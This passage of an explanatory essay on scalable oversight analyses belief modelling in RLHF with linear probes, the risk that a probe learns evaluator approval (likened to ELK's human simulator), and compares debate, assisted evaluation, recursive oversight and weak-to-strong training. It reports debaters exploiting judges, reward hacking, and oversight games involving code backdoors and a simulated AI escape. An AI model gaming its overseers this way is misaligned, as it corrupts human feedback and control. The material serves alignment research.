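The guarantee holds again under a stricter requirement, that every λ̂(ξ) is a combination of believed vectors whose coefficients add up to 1. One exact rating would also determine the missing constant, as long as it used the same scale as the comparisons. That is hard to arrange because the Bradley–Terry formula measures returns in units that depend on how randomly the evaluator chooses, so a rating of seven out of ten has no fixed value on that scale.

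### Counting the labels

A single probe has far fewer parameters than a whole network, so it might seem to need little feedback. Lang and Forré give no bound on the number of labels needed, but a simple count, which is not in their paper, gives a minimum.

Suppose the developer places no restrictions on the weights, and the activations λ̂(ξ) of all possible trajectories span D dimensions. Exact recovery requires the believed vectors of the judged observations to span the same space. Since n vectors span at most n dimensions, evaluators have to judge at least D different observations. Repeated judgments of the same observation reduce noise but add no dimensions. Active selection can avoid wasted questions, but it cannot reduce the number of different observations required below D.

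For one layer of Llama-3 8B, D could be as high as 4,096. The table shows what that means for judgments of different lengths. The second row assumes that rating errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the developer wants a root-mean-square error of 0.5 in the predicted ratings of the judged observations. With least squares, the average variance of those predictions is D/n, so n must be 4D.

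| | Judgments | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 4 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratings | 4,096 | 341 | 16,384 |
| Noisy ratings | 16,384 | 1,365 | 65,536 |

Developers already collect tens of thousands of short judgments for ordinary RLHF, so they could also collect the number of ratings in the five-minute column. If a full review of a 16-hour task takes four hours, as we guessed earlier, the ratings would take one person more than eight working years even if they were exact.

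In practice, D may be much smaller than the number of activations, because trajectories from a single task probably vary mainly in a limited number of ways. With 100 dimensions, the noisy case needs only 400 judgments. A developer could also restrict the weights to the directions in which activations vary most. But activations may vary very little in ordinary data along the direction that represents a rare security hole, so this restriction could exclude what the developer wants to learn about.

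Probes can also perform well with fewer labels than weights. Kantamneni and colleagues treated about 1,000 examples as enough for their probes, although Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations per token at each layer. Such probes rely on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that selects one solution when many fit the data. Directions that never appear in the training examples get a weight of zero, which works well as long as new examples resemble the training examples.

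Errors matter more in reward learning, because policy training searches for behaviour with high scores and may find it in directions that evaluators never judged. Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks also had a correct answer for each text. There seem to be no comparable counts for linear probes that predict human ratings, so 1,000 labels is an optimistic guess.

### A probe that predicts approval

A more serious problem would remain even with unlimited labels. Developers train foundation models on many reviews, and often also train them to produce answers that people like, so a model's activations may include a feature for whether an evaluator would approve. A probe that uses this feature can fit all the feedback without learning anything about what the evaluator values. Lang and Forré do not work through this case, but their definitions make it easy to analyse.

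Add a fifth feature to the code-review example, whose strength is the rating the reviewer would give. Both models can predict that rating, so the feature has the same strength in λ̂ and ε̂. For o₅, the believed features are (0, 0, 0, 1, 2) and the true ones are (1, 0, 0, 1, 2). Each probe in this table fits all five of her ratings exactly:

| Probe | Weights | Fitted rating of o₅ | Learned return of o₅ |
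|---|---|---|---|
| Her values | (−5, −2, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | −3 |
| Approval only | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest weights | (−0.14, −0.06, 0.03, 0.06, 0.97) | 2 | 1.86 |

The difference between the first two probes is (5, 2, −1, −2, 1). Adding it changes no rating but raises the learned return of o₅ by 5 points. The belief model is therefore not complete, so the theorem about complete covering models does not apply. The model still covers the true belief model, because the first probe gives the right returns.

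The approval probe scores each trajectory by its believed return G_O(O(ξ)), which is the same quantity that ordinary RLHF learns. With this probe, modelling the evaluator's beliefs would have no effect.

Regularisation favours the wrong probe in this example, because one weight of about 1 can replace four weights of up to 5. The result depends on how strongly the network represents approval. If the fifth feature were a tenth as strong, the probe with the smallest weights would score o₅ at −1.7, which is closer to the true return of −3.

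Further feedback does not help. If someone points out the vulnerability in o₅ and the reviewer rates it again, her rating falls to −3. But the approval feature for this new observation is also −3, so both probes still fit.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Its developers train a "reporter" that uses the system's internal activations to answer questions about the vault, including whether the diamond is still there. They can check the answers only in cases people understand.

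Two kinds of reporter do equally well in those cases. The direct translator reports the information the system has, and the human simulator reports what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator reports a theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The approval probe is like the human simulator, because it predicts the rating a person would give.

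Belief models improve on direct training in one respect. In direct training, if the developers mistakenly label some stolen diamonds as safe, those labels favour the simulator, because the translator's answers contradict them. With a belief model and an accurate ε̂, the probe that represents the evaluator's values also fits her mistaken ratings. The mistakes therefore no longer favour the simulator, though the ratings provide no evidence against it.

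Errors in ε̂ bring the disadvantage back. Suppose the adapted model represents the reviewer as 40% sure that o₅ contains a vulnerability, when she actually noticed nothing. Her true weights then predict a rating of 2 − 0.4 × 5 = 0, but she gave it a 2. A probe that relies on an accurate approval feature has no such error, so it fits the data better.

This is also a reason to be careful with models like Centaur. Centaur is trained to predict people's choices, so it may represent approval especially strongly. A model that imitates evaluators well could therefore make it harder to learn what they value.

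### Ruling out the approval probe

The most obvious remedy is to restrict the allowed weights. If the developer requires the fifth weight to be zero, only the correct probe fits the ratings of o₁ to o₅, and the model is complete again. In a real network, though, the representation of approval will not be labeled and may be spread over many directions.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried a comparable clean-up on three tasks. One language model described eight autoencoder features, another ranked them by relevance, and the team dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two tasks, this improved the probes' ranking accuracy on unfamiliar data by 2 and 5 percentage points. The third task seemed to need all eight features. A developer could use such descriptions to look for approval features, but a few successes on simple tasks do not show that the search would find them all.

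Fitting a probe to the ratings and forbidding the direction it finds would be a risky way to rule out the approval direction. The evaluator's real values also predict her ratings, so the fitted direction may contain part of them. Forbidding it could rule out the correct weights, and the developer's model would then no longer cover the true one. Even a successful ban would leave close substitutes for approval, such as a confident tone or code that passes simple tests.

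A better constraint uses what the developer knows about the trajectories. Programs o₁ and o₅ differ only in whether the reviewer notices the vulnerability, so a developer who planted both faults can require the probe to give both the same return. Their true features, (1, 0, 0, 1, −3) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 2), differ only in the fifth feature, approval, so this requirement forces the fifth weight to zero. The developer only needs to know that the two programs are equally bad, not how bad a vulnerability is.

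One such pair rules out one direction, but a large network may have many that resemble approval. The method also works only for faults that the developer can plant or identify. A probe could satisfy all these constraints by predicting the approval of a better-informed reviewer who would find every planted fault. It would still overrate programs with faults nobody thought of. Christiano, Cotra and Xu encountered the same problem, since a reporter can also simulate a more careful human.

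The approval feature might also be less harmful than the example assumes. In the experiments by Steele and colleagues, the directions that held Anna's belief about the cup's colour held its real colour when the question was about reality. If a model represents the quality of a program in the same way, the feature would hold the evaluator's verdict in ε̂ and the model's own verdict in λ̂. A probe on the feature would then score o₅ by what the model knows about the vulnerability. But the probe would also replace the evaluator's judgment of how much a vulnerability matters with the model's. Whether networks represent quality this way is an empirical question.

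The developer can use the approval probe even if they cannot rule it out. The approval probe and the probe with the reviewer's true values both score o₃ at 3, but they differ by 5 points on o₅. A large disagreement between probes that fit the ratings equally well suggests that the evaluator may have misjudged the trajectory, so that trajectory is a good candidate for careful inspection. Standard training returns only one probe, so the developer has to search specifically for others that disagree with it.

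### No test of the full procedure so far

As of October 2026, a brief search found no published experiment that tests this procedure from start to finish, though it could have missed one. Lang and Forré leave such tests to future work. The closest later theory seems to be *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), which also covers learning rewards from preferences when part of the situation is hidden. The learning algorithm estimates the hidden state from the history, and the reward depends on that estimate. Because the estimate is the algorithm's, not the evaluator's, the theory does not address evaluators who are mistaken about what they saw.

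A first test would not need a very capable policy. Researchers could plant vulnerabilities in a few thousand short programs, have reviewers rate the programs under a time limit, and then ask which vulnerabilities they noticed. They could then fit one probe for each of the three versions of ε̂ and compare the probes with an ordinary reward model. The programs whose vulnerabilities the reviewers missed would be the most informative. If a probe gives those programs high scores, it has learned to predict approval. If it scores them about as low as similar programs whose vulnerabilities the reviewers caught, the correction for mistaken beliefs has worked, at least for that type of vulnerability.

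## How belief modelling compares with other scalable oversight proposals

Belief modelling changes how the developer interprets the evaluator's judgments without changing the judgments themselves. Other scalable oversight proposals intervene before the evaluator gives her judgments, by improving what she knows or choosing what she judges. In an appendix to their paper, Lang and Forré restate several of these proposals in terms of belief models, which makes each one's assumptions easier to see.

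With a belief model, the developer fits weights using ε̂, an estimate of what the evaluator believed, and then applies them to λ̂, the features that a capable model finds in the full trajectory. In the other proposals, the developer uses λ̂ for both steps. This assumes that the evaluator understood everything the model understands, and each proposal tries to make that assumption true or harmless.

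| Proposal | What changes | When it gives the right return function |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Nothing | The evaluator makes no relevant mistakes |
| Assisted evaluation | The evaluator's beliefs | Help removes every relevant mistake |
| Easy-to-hard training | Which trajectories she judges | She understands them all, and their features span those of the harder ones |
| Weak-to-strong training | How the learner generalises | The learner picks up her values but not her mistakes |
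| Belief modelling | How the developer reads her ratings | The belief model covers the true one and is complete |

The comparison applies to reward models that are linear probes on a capable network. Lang and Forré call their summaries of the other proposals coarse.

### Showing the evaluator what she missed

Assisted evaluation, which Lang and Forré call amplified oversight, uses AI to help people judge AI. The simplest form is a model-written critique:

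1. The policy writes a program.
2. A model lists the faults it finds, ideally with the lines where they occur.
3. The reviewer checks the list against the program and gives her rating.
4. The developer fits a reward model to the ratings as usual.

In the code-review example, the reviewer rated program o₅ at 2 because she missed its vulnerability. If a critique points to the faulty line, she lowers the rating to −3, and an ordinary fit to the true features then gives vulnerabilities the correct weight of −5. If such help makes her believed features match the true ones for every trajectory, any weight change that alters a return also alters a rating, so her ratings leave no ambiguity about the return function.

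In practice, assistance will help reviewers notice more vulnerabilities, but not all of them. If a critique raises the share a reviewer notices from 50% to 90%, the weight from an ordinary fit moves from −2.5 to −4.5, which may well be good enough.

Reading a critique could take far less time than finding the same faults unaided. Lang and Forré cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which model-written critiques of summaries helped people find flaws they would have missed. But a critique can also invent a fault, which the reviewer can check by looking at the line in question, or omit one, in which case it doesn't help her find it.

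### Letting two models argue

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, deals with omissions by adding an opponent who benefits from pointing them out. It works like this:

1. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, such as "this program is safe" and "this program has a vulnerability".
2. They respond to each other's arguments over several rounds.
3. A person or a weaker model reads the transcript and picks the winner.
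4. If the developer uses debate for training, the winner gets the reward, so the models learn to persuade the judge.

The judge has to recognise the vulnerability when a debater shows it to her, but she does not have to find it herself. Debate gives the right feedback if true claims are easier to defend in front of this judge than false ones.

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier results as mixed. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without hidden information, it did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

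Their own study includes five experiments with 507 people in total. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate took a few minutes to read. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

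| | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The gain in the first row is less impressive than it looks because participants began below 50%. Debates that only confused them into guessing would still have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right at the end, which is not reliably better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 does not support this.

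It also takes many labels of this quality to match one perfect label. Under the (2p − 1)² rule for noisy labels, where p is accuracy, it takes more than 40 labels at 57.6% accuracy or about 11 at 65.3%, but each label at 65.3% requires several judges.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate improved the accuracy of judges with mainstream or sceptical views by 6.9% overall, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%.

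With AI judges, the results vary by model. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches its positive conclusion in domains with verifiable answers, where it compares debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer.

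A judge's accuracy on fixed transcripts may not last once developers train the debaters to win. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of such training. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

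In most of these experiments, the task is to decide which of two answers is correct. In the code-review example, that corresponds to deciding whether a program has a vulnerability. We still need the reviewer's ratings to learn how much a vulnerability matters.

### When the AI is usually right

Consultancy with assigned answers is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. Evaluators know that real systems are right much more often, so they have good reason to trust them. *Confirmation bias* examines whether simple kinds of help still work under these conditions.

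In the 2022 experiments by Bowman and colleagues, people chatting with a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, both in a reanalysis of the original data and in a replication. This suggests that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

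A person who answers the questions they are sure of and defers to the model on the rest can beat the model without evaluating its arguments. Suppose the person knows 20% of the answers for certain, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. If the model improves to 95%, they score 96%, so the person's contribution falls from 6 percentage points to 1.

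The first new experiment used questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban that participants were unlikely to know anything about. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, talked to an OpenAI model from 2023, then answered again. The model's answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants also read model-written arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate.

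Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Those who read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned test showed no significant benefit. In an exploratory analysis, however, the arguments helped on questions the model got wrong.

That exploratory result may matter more than the overall score. An evaluator who approves every answer from this model is right 75% of the time, but her labels contain no information about which answers are wrong. An evaluator with the same accuracy who catches some of the errors is much more useful for training.

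The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. They first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. Half also received AI-generated questions to research, such as the exact meaning of a word in the translation.

The research questions did not help. Participants who received them scored 73% and the others scored 74%. In the first wave of participants, the questions seemed to reduce accuracy slightly. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop early or research for longer, but that wave was also smaller.

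After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have treated confirmation of any one of its claims as support for its conclusion. A separate group of ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73% accuracy. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment. This group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so these results are only weak evidence that seeing the AI's answer first can do harm.

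These negative results cover only two simple kinds of assisted evaluation, using models from 2023. Experts thought that only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help a non-expert, and a current model might write better ones. But a current model would also make fewer obvious mistakes. In the first experiment, many participants who rejected a wrong answer did so because the model contradicted itself, which evaluators can't count on.

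The increase in confidence is a useful warning for belief modelling. An evaluator's belief about a program depends on both the code and what she thinks of the system that wrote it, so a developer who models only her reading of the code will get ε̂ wrong.

### Using helpers to train better helpers

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends assisted evaluation to tasks that people cannot judge even with today's models:

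1. People train helpers on narrow tasks they can judge, such as tracing where a program uses a password.
2. A reviewer uses the helpers to judge whole programs.
3. The developer fits a reward model to her ratings and trains a more capable system on it.
4. That system helps people judge still harder work, and the process repeats.

Each helper needs its own human feedback, so the total effort may be large, but the individual judgments are smaller and easier. The final return function is right if every helper is reliable enough for the step that depends on it. If the first helper overlooks a type of password leak, the reviewer may reward leaks of that type, and the next helper may learn to overlook them too.

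Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how errors accumulate in a closely related scheme. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. They use Elo ratings, so the overseer's chance of success in a single step follows the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

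where G is the overseer's rating in a particular oversight game and H is the rating of the system trying to get past it. All the steps have to succeed, so the probabilities multiply.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game for either side. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 300 points when both sides are equally able.

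| Steps | Success per step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Smaller steps are safer individually, but past a certain point the extra steps cost more than they gain.

To get realistic parameters, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other and fitted curves to the results. With a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of steps, the predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

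Debate did best because more capable judges won more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. *Confirmation bias* points out that the questions did not get harder as the judges got better, so a stronger judge may simply have known more of the answers.

No people took part in these games, so the figures are little evidence of how well a human reviewer with AI helpers would do. They do suggest that a chain of overseers can fail often even when the developer chooses its length well.

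### Asking only about easy cases

Easy-to-hard training avoids mistaken feedback by not asking for it:

1. The developer selects trajectories that the evaluator can judge correctly.
2. She rates only those.
3. The developer fits a reward model to her ratings.
4. The reward model scores the harder trajectories as well.

For the code reviewer, this means leaving out program o₅. Her ratings of the other four programs determine all four weights correctly, including −5 for vulnerabilities. The reward model can then score o₅ at −3 if it detects the vulnerability she missed.

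Lang and Forré show that, with unrestricted weights, the ambiguity disappears exactly when the feature vectors of the hard trajectories are weighted sums of those of the easy ones. This condition fails if a hard trajectory has a feature that all the easy ones lack. For example, suppose every easy program is a single file, but some hard programs have vulnerabilities that arise only when several files interact. If the network represents these vulnerabilities as a separate feature, ratings of easy programs do not constrain that feature's weight.

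The evaluator can make each judgment quickly and without help, but a linear probe still needs the same minimum number of different trajectories. Someone also has to decide which cases are easy, and the evaluator's confidence is an unreliable guide. For example, she felt no doubt about o₅ because she did not notice anything wrong with it.

The evidence is mixed on whether confidence indicates accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right. In the second experiment of *Confirmation bias*, research increased people's confidence in wrong answers too. A safer approach is to test the evaluator on programs with planted faults and count a type of program as easy only if she reliably finds the faults.

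Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues as evidence that models can generalise in this way. In that study, training on easy science and mathematics questions also helped with hard ones. Those questions have correct answers that do not depend on anyone's values, so the study does not show whether someone's taste in simple programs predicts her taste in complicated ones.

### Learning from flawed labels anyway

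Weak-to-strong training keeps the mistaken feedback and relies on the learner to see past it:

1. A weak evaluator labels everything, including cases she misjudges.
2. The developer trains a much stronger model on those labels.
3. If all goes well, the strong model learns what she was trying to judge, which it already understands better than she does.

This method requires no more human effort than ordinary RLHF. In Lang and Forré's terms, the two methods use the same incorrect belief model. If the learner reproduces every rating, it learns the observation return function, including the mistakes in the ratings. The method therefore works only if something in the learner or its training stops it from fitting those mistakes.

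Whether that happens depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the reviewer misses one vulnerability in five, and nothing about the programs predicts which. A strong model that predicts her most likely yes-or-no label for whether a program is vulnerable will always be right, because she is right 80% of the time. A return function fitted to her ratings would give vulnerabilities a weight of −4 instead of −5, which is too mild but usually leads to the same choices.

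Suppose the human evaluator misses every vulnerability that involves two files but catches all others. The strong model can recognise programs with two-file vulnerabilities and learn that she approves of them. A more capable model may be better at predicting such mistakes, so greater capability does not necessarily help.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023, using small language models as stand-ins for human evaluators. Strong models trained on the small models' labels generally outperformed the small models, but without extra techniques they did much worse than they could have with correct labels. The small models' mistakes may also differ from those of a hurried person.

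Lang and Forré regard their proposal as an approach to weak-to-strong generalisation because it also learns from an evaluator with faulty beliefs. But they ask the developer to state the evaluator's mistakes instead of hoping that training will filter them out.

### Combining the approaches

One combination that Lang and Forré explicitly suggest is to fit the probe only on observations where ε̂ correctly describes the evaluator's beliefs. These include the easy cases, where her beliefs are true, as well as cases where she is wrong in a way the developer knows about.

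For example, if the reviewer confirms that she saw no vulnerability in o₅, the developer can keep that program as training data, whereas easy-to-hard training would discard it. The extra data are most valuable when the reviewer fully understands few cases, but the developer also has to verify what she believed, not just what she got right.

Another possibility is to model the beliefs of an evaluator who has AI help. The observation then includes the program and the critique or debate, and ε̂ represents what she believes after reading both. Help would make the belief model easier to use in two ways:

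- **More of the faults show up in her beliefs.** A critique can make her aware of faults she would never find alone, so that her ratings reveal how much she minds them.
- **Errors in ε̂ do less damage.** If she is 10% sure of a vulnerability and the developer assumes 20%, the inferred weight is half what it should be. If a critique makes her 90% sure and the developer assumes certainty, the weight is off by only a tenth.

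The belief model could in turn limit the harm from misleading help. Suppose a debater convinces the reviewer that o₄, which is valid and safe, contains a vulnerability. She rates it 2 − 5 = −3. An ordinary reward model would learn to undervalue safe, valid code. A developer who knows what she believed would instead learn from the same rating that she gives vulnerabilities a weight of −5.

Modelling these beliefs requires predicting how people respond to arguments, and language models may not do this well enough. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave AI judges the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of human judges. With debate, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%. This gap is a problem for a belief model, which should make the same mistakes as the person it imitates, although the paper treats the AI judges' higher accuracy as an advantage.

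Researchers have tried combining some assisted methods. *Confirmation bias* used an interactive chat with arguments for both sides, and Carro and colleagues tested panels of human and AI judges. A brief search found no test of either combined with belief modelling.

### Better judgments or better interpretation

Some researchers would use scarce oversight effort to improve human judgments, and others would use it to interpret flawed ones. In a made-up example, a reviewer has 100 hours to check programs for vulnerabilities under each approach. Without help, she takes five minutes per program and notices half of all vulnerabilities. Reading a critique adds two and a half minutes per program and raises the share she notices to 90%. She can instead spend one extra minute per program listing the faults she noticed, and the developer uses this list as a belief model.

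| Method | Ratings | Inferred weight on vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 1,200 | −2.5 |
| Rating with a critique | 800 | −4.5 |
| Rating with a list of noticed faults | 1,000 | −5 |

Both methods are clearly better than collecting more unaided ratings, even though each produces fewer ratings. Belief modelling does better of the two in the table, but the table leaves out the work of detecting which vulnerabilities the reviewer missed in each program the policy writes during training.

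A model that can do this could also show the vulnerabilities to the reviewer, who can check each line to see whether the model is right. With belief modelling, nobody checks the model's claim, so the developer may never find out if λ̂ or ε̂ is wrong.

Assisted evaluation, however, relies on the assumptions that a person can understand the explanation in the time she has, and that help corrects her more often than it misleads her. The second assumption is harder to defend when training rewards persuasion. A third assumption is that the model can express the relevant information it has learned. If a network's activations represent a subtle flaw that its critiques omit, belief modelling could still use that information.

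Belief modelling assumes that the developer knows what the evaluator believed, that the evaluator weighs those beliefs correctly, and that the probe learns her values rather than predicting her approval. Lang and Forré acknowledge that a learned return function may be unable to process a whole trajectory in a very complex environment, in which case it too would represent the trajectory incorrectly.

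At present, the case for trying assistance first is better, because it has at least some support from experiments with people and a reviewer can reject a bad critique. Belief modelling seems most useful for the mistakes that remain after assistance, and for existing ratings that people cannot easily repeat. Neither approach helps with a fault that no available model can detect.
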